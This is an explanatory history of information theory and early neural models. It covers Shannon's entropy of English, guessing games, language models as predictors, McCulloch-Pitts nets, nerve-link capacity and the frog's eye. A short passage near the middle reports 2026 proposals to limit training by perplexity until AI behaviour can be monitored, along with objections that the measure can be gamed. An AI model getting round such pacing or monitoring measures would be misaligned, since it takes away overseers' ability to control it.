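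The formula has the same form as the physicists' entropy, a measure of the disorder of molecules, and Shannon adopted the name. In the same year, Wiener gave a similar quantity the opposite sign. Entropy is greatest when all the symbols are equally likely and zero when the next symbol is certain. A machine that computes the digits of π therefore has an entropy of zero, however irregular the digits look. A second machine at the receiving end could compute the same digits, so nobody would need to send them.

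In most real messages, each symbol depends on earlier ones. Shannon modelled this with a finite-state source, a process whose probabilities for the next symbol depend only on which of finitely many states it is in. One of his examples has three letters, and the state is the last letter produced.

| Last letter | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
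| C | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/10 |

In the long run, 9 of every 27 letters are A, 16 are B and 2 are C. Three equally likely letters would carry 1.58 bits each. Allowing for their unequal frequencies lowers the figure to 1.25, and allowing for the preceding letter as well lowers it to 0.93. Each step uses more of the source's structure, and the entropy is the uncertainty that remains when an observer has used all of it.

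### Artificial English

Shannon then asked how closely such processes could imitate English. He used an alphabet of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, and made his samples largely by hand. To produce text with the right frequencies of letter pairs, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He then opened it at another page, read on until he met that letter, wrote down the next one, and repeated this with the new letter. The same method works for triples of letters and for words.

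| What the process allows for | Beginning of Shannon's sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing, all 27 symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ ZLPWCFWKCYJ |
| Frequencies of single letters | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS EU LL |
| Frequencies of letter pairs | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE |
| Frequencies of letter triples | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS |
| Frequencies of single words | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT OR |
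| Frequencies of word pairs | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Shannon noticed that each sample of generated text makes reasonable sense over about twice the range that the process takes into account. The process based on word pairs, for example, produced runs of four or more words that fit easily into ordinary sentences. He stopped there because the next stage would have taken enormous labour. He concluded that a complex enough process of this kind can represent a source satisfactorily. The linguist Noam Chomsky disputed this for English in 1956.

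The samples also show how much of English is predictable. Shannon defined redundancy as the share of a message that the statistical structure of its source fixes in advance. The letters A to D above have an entropy of 1.75 bits out of a possible 2, so their redundancy is one eighth. For English he estimated about 50 per cent, counting patterns of up to eight letters. He reached this figure in three ways: by calculating it from the entropies of the approximations, by deleting letters from a text and having someone restore them, and by using results from cryptography.

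Shannon connected his estimate of redundancy with crossword puzzles. In a language without redundancy, every string of letters is a word, so any grid of letters is a crossword. In a highly redundant language, words rarely fit together. By his analysis, large crosswords are just possible at 50 per cent redundancy, and three-dimensional ones would become possible at 33 per cent.

The calculation assumes that any long enough sample of English has the same statistics. Shannon, Blackman and Bode had distrusted the same assumption about aircraft in their work on gun directors. The assumption suits English better because letter frequencies change little from page to page, though word choice differs a good deal between a legal contract and a nursery rhyme.

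### Noise and channel capacity

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information. A teletype machine with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol, so at ten symbols per second its capacity is 50 bits per second. By Shannon's first coding theorem, an error-free channel of capacity *C* can carry a source of entropy *H* at any rate below *C*/*H* symbols per second, and no code can exceed *C*/*H*. A line of 1,000 bits per second could thus carry about 571 of the letters A to D per second.

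Noise complicates the calculation. In Shannon's example a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second, zeros and ones are equally likely, and one digit in a hundred arrives wrong. The line transmits less than 990 bits of information per second, because the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong. If the line were so noisy that the output had nothing to do with the input, half of the digits would still be right by chance. Subtracting the wrong digits would then give a rate of 500 bits per second, although the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

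Shannon instead subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty. The receiver of a digit on the first line knows it is right with probability 0.99 and wrong with probability 0.01. The entropy of these two probabilities is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits per second, so the line carries 919 bits per second. If an observer could see both ends of the line and send corrections on a separate wire, that wire would need a capacity of the same 81 bits per second to correct all but a negligible share of the errors.

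Nobody could send corrections that way in practice, so engineers made messages more reliable by repeating them. If the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the errors on Shannon's line fall from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, but the speed falls to a third. With five repetitions, the errors fall to about 1 in 100,000 and the speed to a fifth. It seemed that errors could approach zero only if the speed did too.

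Shannon's theorem for noisy channels contradicts this. At any rate below the capacity, some code makes errors as rare as the user likes without slowing the line any further. The line with 1 per cent errors can carry 900 bits per second almost perfectly. Above the capacity, no code can do this, and sending 1,000 bits per second through this line leaves the receiver uncertain about at least 81 of them.

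In a block as long as 1,000 digits, the noise usually changes about ten, so each block sent is likely to arrive as one of about 2⁸¹ different blocks. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks, the sender can choose about 2⁹¹⁹ of them whose altered versions almost never coincide. The receiver can then almost always tell which one the sender meant, and each block conveys about 919 bits.

Shannon proved that such a code exists without constructing one. He averaged the error rate over a large family of codes and showed that the average could be as small as he liked, so at least one code in the family had to be that good. Engineers did not find practical codes that come close to the limit until the 1990s. Block coding also causes a delay, because the receiver must wait for a whole block before reading it. This delay matters much more for a gun director, which has to aim within seconds, than for a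 telegram.

### People, machines and Weaver's essay

These theorems apply whatever the source or receiver is made of, because a source enters the calculation only as a set of probabilities. Shannon's list of sources includes written English, German and Chinese, telephone speech converted into digits, and processes invented by mathematicians. He thus put a person writing a letter and a machine reading out random numbers in the same class, without arguing that they are alike in other respects. He reached this comparison by leaving out what distinguishes a writer from a machine, whereas Wiener had reached it by asking how a hand finds a pencil.

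Many readers met the theory in a 1949 book that combined Shannon's paper with an essay by Warren Weaver, who had headed the wartime section on fire control. In the essay, *Recent Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Weaver applied Shannon's five parts to conversation. The speaker's brain is the source, the voice is the transmitter, the air is the channel, the listener's ear and auditory nerve are the receiver, and the listener's brain is the destination. Weaver took communication to include every way one mind can affect another, including through music and ballet. He added that for some purposes it should also include one mechanism affecting another, such as when equipment tracks an aeroplane and guides a missile towards it.

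Weaver distinguished three problems of communication, of which Shannon's paper had addressed only the first. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols arrive, the semantic problem is how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is whether the message changes the receiver's conduct as the sender wished. He argued that Shannon's theory mattered for all three, because the accuracy of the symbols limits how accurately they can convey meaning. He also suggested adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram to match the statistical character of the message to the capacities of the audience, and hinted that an overcrowded message would confuse people, much as an overloaded channel produces errors.

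Weaver was right that the technical limit constrains the other two, but his further suggestions were analogies without calculations. Shannon could calculate the uncertainty of a noisy line because he had a list of the possible symbols and their probabilities. Nobody had such a list of the possible meanings of a sentence, and without one a semantic receiver could not have a capacity in bits. Weaver's essay gave psychologists and social scientists a reason to read an engineering paper, and Shannon warned in 1956 against some of the uses they made of it.

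### The guessing game

Shannon himself brought people into the theory by experiment. To measure the entropy of English directly, he needed the frequencies of long sequences of letters, but the published tables covered at most three letters. If nothing is known except that there are 26 letters, each letter carries 4.70 bits. Taking account of single-letter frequencies reduces this to 4.14, pairs to 3.56 and triples to about 3.3.

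For longer stretches of text, Shannon used word frequencies. He assumed that the *n*th most common word has a probability of 0.1/*n* and got 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 per letter. He mistakenly calculated that the probabilities add up to one at the 8,727th word. They do so at about the 12,370th, which gives about 9.7 bits per word, or 2.2 per letter. The error did not affect the experiment that followed, which used a different source of statistics.

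Anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without being able to state them. That knowledge lets a proofreader correct a misprint and a listener finish somebody else's sentence. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon drew on it by having a person guess a passage one character at a time. He corrected each wrong guess before the person went on to the next character, so the person always had the true preceding text in view.

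In the run Shannon printed, the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69 per cent, counting spaces. The errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables. In "the room was not very light", the guesser missed the first three letters of "room", all of "not", the *v* of "very" and the *i* of "light", and got everything else right.

Shannon wrote out the result with a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every wrong one. He argued that this line, though mostly dashes, contains exactly as much information as the original passage. Suppose the guesser has an identical twin who always guesses the same way in the same situation. Anybody who holds the line can recover the whole text by asking the twin to guess the passage, keeping the guess where there is a dash and replacing it where there is a letter. Two such people, one at each end of a wire, could communicate by sending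 only the letters they fail to predict.

Real twins would not do, because the twins must be "mathematically, not just biologically identical". Shannon therefore proposed to replace them with a list of one person's best guesses for the next letter after every possible sequence of letters. The list turns the reader into a machine that takes in text and puts out a prediction, like the second computer that reproduces the digits of π. Nobody could compile such a list in practice, because with 27 symbols there are already about 206 trillion sequences of ten.

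Shannon's argument describes a reader by input and output, as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had described animals and torpedoes in 1943. Shannon, however, was measuring English rather than explaining how people read, so he needed the guesser only to be consistent. People are not perfectly consistent, but his upper limit on the entropy holds even if their guesses are not the best possible.

### Bounds on the entropy of English

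In another version of the game, the person kept guessing until right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses, which yielded more information from each character. The passage, about a friend who discovered that a motorcycle has no reverse, had 102 characters. The guesser got 79 on the first attempt, 8 on the second, 3 on the third, 2 each on the fourth and fifth, and needed more than five guesses for the remaining 8. The *r* of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the *v* took 17, but the guesser got each of the three letters after the *v* on the first attempt.

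To see how prediction improves with context, Shannon drew a hundred samples of fifteen characters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. A test subject guessed each sample from its first character, using tables of letter frequencies, a list of common words and a dictionary. In a similar test, the subject knew the preceding 100 characters. Shannon calculated the figures for no context and for one character directly from frequency tables.

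| Characters already known | Right at first guess, per cent | Lower bound, bits | Upper bound, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 66 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With 100 characters known, the entropy of English thus lay between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon put it at roughly one bit, with a redundancy of about 75 per cent, up from his 1948 estimate of 50 per cent. The guesser did slightly worse with 14 characters known than with 7, which can only be chance, because figures from a hundred trials are rough. Shannon wrote of "the subject" in the singular and thanked his wife Mary and his colleague B. M. Oliver for help with the experiments. He also reported that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry usually gave somewhat poorer scores, so the numbers describe a good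 guesser reading a particular kind of prose.

He also had the subject work backwards, guessing the character before the ones already known. People find this much harder, yet the number of correct first guesses fell only from 70 to 66 out of 101. Mathematically, the entropy of a text is the same in both directions.

There is a gap between Shannon's upper and lower bounds because languages with different uncertainties can produce the same guess counts. For example, the first guess might be right three times in four, and the second always right when the first fails. If every letter is a choice between two candidates with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits per letter. If half of the letters are certain and the other half are even choices between two, the guess counts are the same but the uncertainty is only 0.5 bits. For these counts, Shannon's formulas give 0.81 as the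 upper bound and 0.5 as the lower.

A reader who thinks *e* slightly more probable than *a* and a reader who is almost sure of *e* make the same guess, so a guess shows which letter a reader thinks most likely but not how likely the reader thinks each letter is. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), Thomas Cover and Roger King addressed this by having subjects divide an imaginary stake among the 27 symbols. How fast the stake grew depended on how well the bets matched the real probabilities. Cover and King estimated the entropy at about 1.3 bits per character, at the top of Shannon's range.

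### Language models as guessers

Large language models learn from almost the same game as Shannon's. They are computer programs that can have billions or more adjustable numbers, which developers set by having the program repeatedly predict the next token of a text. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages four or five characters. The program gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary instead of making a single guess, so it is the kind of bettor that Cover and King wanted. If it gave the true next token a probability of 1/8, its score is log₂ 8, or three bits, as for the letter C in Shannon's code. Training lowers the average score, which is the number of bits per token that an ideal code based on the program's predictions would need.

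Unlike Shannon's twins, two copies of such a program can also make exactly the same predictions from the same text, and if they do, one can compress a message into the bits that the other needs to restore it.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used three public models and one they had trained themselves to measure how the average score changes as a model sees more of a text. The main comparison used 30,000 passages from a large collection of web pages. With 100 characters of context, the models scored within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had read his results as approaching a plateau at around 100 characters, but the models' score kept falling slowly up to the longest context tested, about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off.

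The average fell partly because, as the preceding text grew longer, the models could predict a larger share of tokens with near certainty. Poetry was harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and its score, unlike theirs, seemed to reach a plateau.

A model's score is only an upper limit on the true entropy, so a fall in the score might reflect how the models work as well as the structure of English. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also looked for long-range structure without a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred at a given distance, and found small but real correlations between characters thousands of places apart. They also considered a simple explanation, that a longer text reveals its topic more clearly and the topic makes some words more likely. They calculated that if this were the whole explanation, text on any single topic would need to have less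 than half a bit of uncertainty per character, or only a few bits per word.

Shannon's 1951 measurement of how uncertain a reader is after 100 characters has held up, but the result shows that it is not a fixed property of English, since the uncertainty still depends on the length and type of text at 10,000 characters. Shannon had expected some of this and had warned that over longer stretches the figures become erratic and depend more on the kind of text.

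The agreement at 100 characters does not show that people and models predict the same way. One of the public models learned from up to 9 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The four models also disagreed most with one another below 100 characters, where rules of spelling and grammar ought to help most.

Researchers often state these scores as perplexity, a measure that Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced for speech recognition in 1977. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average score in bits, which gives the number of equally likely alternatives that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. The source that emits the letters A to D, with 1.75 bits per letter, has a perplexity of about 3.4, and English at one bit per character has a perplexity of 2.

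In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers adopt perplexity as a shared metric and agree not to train models past certain levels until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI also released its scores for 13 models on a sample of its own computer code. From these, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to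 predict text, and misses the later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems. He added that developers could manipulate the measure and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. As an example of the first problem, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal scores for prediction but rated 127 and 149 on an index of capability. On manipulation, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model which never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support the proposal, as one limit among several.

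## The nerve cell as a logic element, 1943 to 1959

Shannon showed in his master's thesis that Boole's algebra of logic describes relay circuits. In 1943 the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young mathematician Walter Pitts applied the same kind of logic to nerve cells. A nerve cell, or neuron, either sends an impulse along its fibre or stays silent, and a stronger stimulus does not make the impulse larger. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts treated each impulse as a proposition, roughly "this cell has just received enough stimulation to fire". The connections between cells become logical relations between propositions, and anyone who knows the connections can calculate what the network will do. They cited three books on logic and did not mention Shannon.

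McCulloch and Pitts's paper came out in the same year as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" and contains a similar account of purpose, as activity that reduces the difference between signals from the senses and some activity inside the nerve net. But McCulloch and Pitts also proposed an inner structure for organisms, a subject that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had deliberately left aside.

### Five assumptions and a threshold

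A synapse is a junction where the fibre of one cell meets the next cell. Some synapses excite the next cell and others inhibit it. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that:

1. A cell's activity is all-or-none.
2. A cell fires only if a fixed number of its exciting synapses are active at nearly the same time (within about a quarter of a millisecond). This number, the threshold, does not depend on the cell's past activity.
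3. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse, a little over half a millisecond.
4. One active inhibiting synapse is enough to stop the cell from firing at that moment.
5. The connections never change.

In the 1943 McCulloch-Pitts model, time advances in steps of one synaptic delay. A cell fires at step *t* if, at step *t* − 1, the number of its active excitatory synapses reached its threshold and no inhibitory synapse was active.

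Suppose that cell 3 has a threshold of two. Its behaviour depends on the synapses it receives from cells 1 and 2.

| Synapses from cell 1 | Synapses from cell 2 | Cell 3 fires one step after | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| two exciting | none | cell 1 fires | delay |
| two exciting | two exciting | either cell fires | OR |
| one exciting | one exciting | both cells fire together | AND |
| two exciting | one inhibiting | cell 1 fires and cell 2 does not | AND NOT |

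A plain NOT would be a cell that fires whenever another cell is silent. These four operations cannot produce it, because if every cell in the net is silent, none can fire at the next step. To build a NOT, the designer replaces cell 1 in the last row with a cell that fires at every step.

McCulloch and Pitts proved two results about loop-free nets built from these parts. First, logical expressions of this kind can describe the behaviour of every such net. Second, for any statement about the recent past of the inputs that is false when all the inputs are silent, there is a net with a cell that fires exactly when the statement is true. Many different nets can compute the same statement, so an observer who knows only the behaviour cannot tell which net produced it.

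### The heat illusion

A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, but one that stays there feels cold. McCulloch and Pitts designed a net of six cells that behaves in this way. Two cells are the skin's receptors for heat and cold, and the firing of two others represents the sensations of heat and cold. McCulloch and Pitts assumed for simplicity that the sensation of cold requires the cold receptor to fire at two time steps in a row. The remaining cells, *a* and *b*, keep a short record of what the cold receptor did.

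- Cell *a* fires one step after the cold receptor fires.
- The "cold" cell fires one step after *a* and the cold receptor fire together, which happens only if the cold has lasted.
- Cell *b* fires one step after *a* fires and the cold receptor does not, which happens when the cold has just stopped.
- The "heat" cell fires one step after either the heat receptor or *b* fires.

The rules give the following results for a touch that lasts one step and a touch that lasts three.

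| Cell | Steps at which it fires, short touch | Steps at which it fires, long touch |
|---|---|---|
| Cold receptor | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| *a* | 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| "Cold" cell | never | 3, 4 |
| *b* | 3 | 5 |
| "Heat" cell | 4 | 6 |

The short touch produces heat and no cold, as in the illusion. The long touch produces cold, then a flash of heat after the object has gone, because *b* fires when a cold stimulus of any length ends. McCulloch and Pitts had written that a longer touch feels only cold, so their net does not quite match their description. One inhibiting synapse from the "cold" cell to *b* would correct this.

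The example shows that an illusion can come from the wiring between the receptors and the brain even if the receptors work perfectly. It does not show that people have this wiring, and McCulloch and Pitts wrote that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to different nets that produce the same illusion. The time scale is also unrealistic, since a touch of three steps would last about two milliseconds.

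The "heat" cell fires in the same way whether the skin has touched a warm object or briefly touched a cold one, so its firing does not show which it was. McCulloch and Pitts concluded more generally that a net's state and inputs determine its next state but not its previous one.

### Loops and Turing machines

In a net without loops, an input affects the net for only a limited number of steps. But if a cell's fibre returns and excites the same cell, one impulse from outside will keep the cell firing at every later step. Its firing then shows only that the impulse came at some time in the past. An impulse that travels round a ring of five cells reaches each cell every fifth step, so the ring works as a clock.

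Loops also allowed McCulloch and Pitts to imitate learning without changing any connections. Suppose food makes an animal's mouth water, and a bell has the same effect after ringing once at mealtime. In their net, the bell cell and the food cell start a loop when they fire together, instead of forming a new or stronger connection. From then on, activity in the loop lets the bell cell trigger the response without the food cell.

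In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing had described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite set of rules. He argued that it could carry out any calculation that a person can do by following rules. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net with a tape, scanners to read it and some means of acting on it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can, and that a net with loops but no tape can compute only some of them. They called both results easy to show and did not print a proof.

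The tape is essential to the comparison. A net of ten cells has only 1,024 possible states, because each cell either fires or does not, and any larger net also has a limited number. Without a tape, a net therefore cannot check whether a text of any length has as many closing brackets as opening ones, because the count may grow larger than its states can record. Such a net is a finite-state device, like the sources Shannon later described.

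McCulloch and Pitts thought they had given Turing's definition of computability a psychological justification, since any number that an organism can compute would be computable by that definition. This follows only if the organism is a net of the kind they assumed.

### The EDVAC report

The first important use of the model was in computer design. The mathematician John von Neumann was advising a group at the University of Pennsylvania planning a computer called EDVAC. In June 1945 he wrote *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which describes a machine that keeps its program in the same memory as its data. He remarked that the neurons of higher animals are all-or-none elements like relays, cited McCulloch and Pitts, and drew the circuits as networks of their simplified neurons, with fixed delays and thresholds. He noted that vacuum tubes or telegraph relays could imitate these neurons.

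The nerve-cell notation let von Neumann work out the logic of the machine without deciding on its electronics. For example, a single cell computes the carry in binary addition if it has a threshold of two and one synapse from each incoming digit. Shannon had already worked out the same operation with relays.

Aspray counts McCulloch, Pitts and von Neumann, along with Shannon, Turing and Wiener, among the people who combined separate studies of information into a coherent discipline. The EDVAC report is a clear example of this, but it is not evidence about brains. Von Neumann borrowed from a theory of the nervous system because it was convenient for describing a computer, and that choice explains some of the later resemblance between computers and diagrams of neurons.

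### Objections to the model

Most of the five assumptions were open to dispute, and McCulloch and Pitts raised several of the objections themselves. Experiments had not settled whether inhibition stops a cell completely or only makes it harder to fire. A cell's threshold changes after it fires, so its past activity affects whether it fires again. Learning alters the nervous system permanently, which contradicts the assumption that connections are fixed.

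They answered with a set of equivalence theorems. For any net that obeys one of these rival assumptions, another net that obeys theirs gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same time. For example, a loop can replace a connection that changes with learning, and a chain of delaying cells can replace a cell that adds up impulses over a longer period.

McCulloch and Pitts conceded that the formal equivalence was not "a factual explanation". They believed that changes in threshold depend on continuous electrical and chemical quantities, and that learning can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. Circulating impulses would probably not survive all of these. The theorems therefore describe what a nervous system can compute but not how it does so.

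None of the theorems dealt with the possibility that the rate or exact timing of impulses carries the information. Physiologists had long known that a sense organ under steady stimulation sends impulses at a rate roughly proportional to the logarithm of the stimulus's strength. Around 1950 they found that cells deep in the brain fire spontaneously and that incoming signals change the cells' firing rate. In 1957 Richard FitzHugh produced evidence from the retina that the total number of impulses over a longer interval matters, rather than whether a single impulse occurs at a given moment.

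McCulloch and Pitts made a bolder claim about psychology. They held that a full description of the nerve net would provide everything psychology could achieve, and that in systems like theirs "Mind no longer goes more ghostly than a ghost". Nobody had such a description for any brain, and by their own argument nobody could work one out from behaviour alone. They did show that networks of simple all-or-none units can carry out logical operations. Later researchers dropped the model's fixed connections, as Frank Rosenblatt did in 1958 with the perceptron, a network that learns.

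### How many bits a nerve link can carry

One argument for the binary model was that it would make the best use of the nerves. In 1952 McCulloch and the British physicist Donald MacKay tested this argument in *The Limiting Information Capacity of a Neuronal Link* by calculating the channel capacity of a single link between two cells. They compared two codes that the link could use.

The first was the all-or-none code of 1943. Successive impulses are at least about a millisecond apart, so time can be divided into one-millisecond slots, each of which either contains an impulse or does not. A slot carries at most one bit, so the link carries at most 1,000 bits per second.

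The second code puts the information in the length of the gap between one impulse and the next. The delay at a synapse is typically about 0.65 milliseconds and varies by less than 0.05, so they assumed that a receiving cell could distinguish two gaps that differ by 0.05 milliseconds. If the gaps range from 1 to 2 milliseconds, there are 20 distinguishable lengths, and each impulse carries log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. The average gap is 1.5 milliseconds, so

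capacity = log₂((2 − 1) / 0.05) / 1.5 = 2.9 bits per millisecond,

or about 2,900 bits per second. A longest gap of 2 milliseconds is close to the best choice. Raising it to 3 gives 5.3 bits per impulse but fewer impulses, and the capacity falls to 2.7 bits per millisecond.

The all-or-none code is itself a timing code with a coarse clock, so a code with finer timing can carry more information. Both codes require impulses to be at least a millisecond apart, but the all-or-none code allows them only on the tick of the clock, while the finer code allows them at any of twenty points between one tick and the next.

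MacKay and McCulloch then tried less favourable figures. A cell cannot sustain a thousand impulses per second, so they took 250 as a reasonable steady limit, with a shortest gap of 4 milliseconds between impulses. Irregular firing might also make the timing less precise, to perhaps 0.3 milliseconds at worst.

| Shortest gap, milliseconds | Precision of timing, milliseconds | Capacity with timing code, bits per second | Capacity with all-or-none code, bits per second |
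|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2,900 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1,090 | 250 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 620 | 250 |

The lower rates are more realistic. Wall, Lettvin and colleagues objected in *Factors Limiting the Maximum Impulse Transmitting Ability of an Afferent System* that earlier estimates assumed 800 to 1,000 impulses per second, which nerves almost never reach in nature.

MacKay and McCulloch also considered a sensory fibre that fires 50 times a second, with gaps of 4 to 36 milliseconds. Each impulse then selects one of 640 positions and carries 9.3 bits, so the fibre carries just under 500 bits per second. They concluded that timing was at least nine times better than the all-or-none code. This overstates the advantage, because it counts only one bit per impulse for the all-or-none code and ignores the information in the empty slots. If the fibre has 250 slots per second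 and fires in a fifth of them, Shannon's formula gives about 180 bits per second for that code, so timing is roughly two and a half times better.

The calculation gives a theoretical upper limit. It treats successive gaps as independent, which MacKay and McCulloch thought exceedingly unlikely. It also covers only a single synapse, and they noted that timing errors grow roughly as the square root of the number of links in a chain. By that rule, the error would grow from 0.05 milliseconds to 1 millisecond after about 400 links, and the advantage would disappear.

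MacKay and McCulloch concluded only that efficiency gives no reason to think the brain ought to be binary. They did not conclude that it uses a timing code, and they declined to reopen the argument over whether it is digital or analogue. They suspected that the useful description of the brain, once found, would be about as remote from the states of single neurons as temperature is from the motion of single molecules.

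Researchers still do not agree on the capacity of a nerve link. Végh and Berki (2023), in *Revisiting neural information, computing and linking capacity*, note that the estimate depends strongly on how neurons are assumed to work, and that the notion of neural information is still fiercely debated.

### The frog's eye

In 1959 McCulloch and Pitts published *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* with the physiologist Jerome Lettvin and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. Bell Labs helped to pay for the experiment, in which they tried to learn what kind of stimulus makes each fibre of the optic nerve fire most. Physiologists had generally assumed that the eye senses light and sends the brain a kind of copy of the image, as a mosaic of impulses.

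A frog suits the question because it hardly moves its eyes except to keep the image steady, and its retina has no central region of sharp vision. It finds food by seeing it move, and will starve among dead insects. Its retina has about a million light receptors, two and a half to three and a half million connecting cells, and half a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors, so the fibres could not carry a fine point-by-point copy of the image.

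Keffer Hartline in the United States and Horace Barlow in Cambridge had already shown, using small spots of light, that each fibre responds to changes over a region of the retina, its receptive field. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots of light were the wrong test, and wanted to show the frog things it would eat or flee from.

They opened a small flap of bone behind the eye or over the brain, laid the frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, and recorded from single fibres with a fine metal electrode. The eye faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. They attached disks, strips and other shapes to small magnets on the inner surface and moved them with a large magnet outside. They also varied the lighting by a factor of about 300.

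They found four main kinds of fibre, and a few others that respond to the general level of darkness.

| Kind of fibre | What makes it fire | Width of receptive field, degrees | Speed of impulses, metres per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | A sharp edge, moving or still | about 2 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Convexity detector | A small dark object with a curved edge | about 7 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Moving-edge detector | Any edge, but only while it moves | about 12 | about 2 |
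| Dimming detector | A sudden drop in light | about 15 | about 10 |

The convexity detectors interested Lettvin and colleagues most. A fibre of this type did not respond when a dark square slightly wider than its receptive field moved through the field edge first, but it responded well when a corner led. It kept firing when a small object entered the field and stopped there, until a tenth of a second of darkness permanently ended the response. They waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye and got no response. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, the response was excellent. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, there was no response. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

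The four kinds of fibre end in four layers of the frog's visual brain, and each layer holds a complete map of the retina. The maps are aligned, so each point in the image has four descriptions, one above the other. When the experimenters cut an optic nerve and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to their original regions and layers.

These results were hard to reconcile with the picture of the eye as a passive transmitter. If the fibres carried a copy of the light, waving a photograph should have changed their firing, and dimming the lamp should have changed it a great deal. The results also explained why earlier experiments had missed so much. Lettvin and colleagues compared the eye to a man who watches clouds and reports them to a weather station in code. An observer could work out the code by looking at the same sky, but not by testing the man with flashes of light.

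In Shannon's terms, the frog's eye is a poor transmitter, because it discards most of the image and passes on only a few of its properties, so the receiver cannot reconstruct the message. A frog needs food and safety more than it needs an accurate picture, so the loss may do it little harm.

The experiment supported one part of the 1943 theory and undercut another. A convexity fibre does behave as if its firing amounted to the proposition that a small dark thing is moving nearby. But the fibres' responses are not simply true or false. They vary with the speed, size or curvature of the object, and Lettvin and colleagues took each fibre to measure how much of a particular quality a stimulus has. They also conceded that their findings made another theory unlikely for the frog, the 1947 proposal by two of them, Pitts and McCulloch, that the brain recognises a shape by putting its image through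 transformations such as enlargement.

The evidence had limits. Lettvin and colleagues found fibres intermediate between the first two kinds, described the responses mostly in words, and restricted their interpretation to the frog. They did not test whether a frog needs the convexity detectors to catch flies. Barlow had suggested in 1953 that frogs pick out prey with the on-off fibres, which Lettvin and colleagues identified with their moving-edge detectors.

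Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that at first neither he nor Hartline believed much of the report, and that Hartline was particularly surprised that some cells respond to movement in one direction and not the other. Barlow then remembered that he had sometimes seen such responses and neglected them. In 1963 he and R. M. Hill found direction-sensitive cells in the rabbit's retina, and later recordings showed that these cells stay direction-sensitive through large changes in light. Barlow also pointed out that all logical schemes treat the variables of the nervous system as binary, "whereas we know that they are not".

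### Perception as the removal of redundancy

Psychologists and physiologists also asked whether Shannon's idea of redundancy could explain what the senses discard. The psychologist Fred Attneave adapted Shannon's guessing game to pictures in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954). He divided a simple drawing of a black ink bottle on a brown table against a white wall into 4,000 cells, in 50 rows and 80 columns. A person guessed the colour of each cell in turn until right. Random guessing would give about 4,000 errors, but six people made between 13 and 26 each.

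From the guessers' errors, Attneave estimated that the picture contains between 34 and 156 bits, compared with 6,340 if all three colours had been equally likely in every cell. Its redundancy is therefore between 97.5 and 99.5 per cent. The guessers went wrong mostly at the edges of the objects, especially where an edge changed direction. Once they noticed that the bottle was symmetrical, they could predict its right side from its left.

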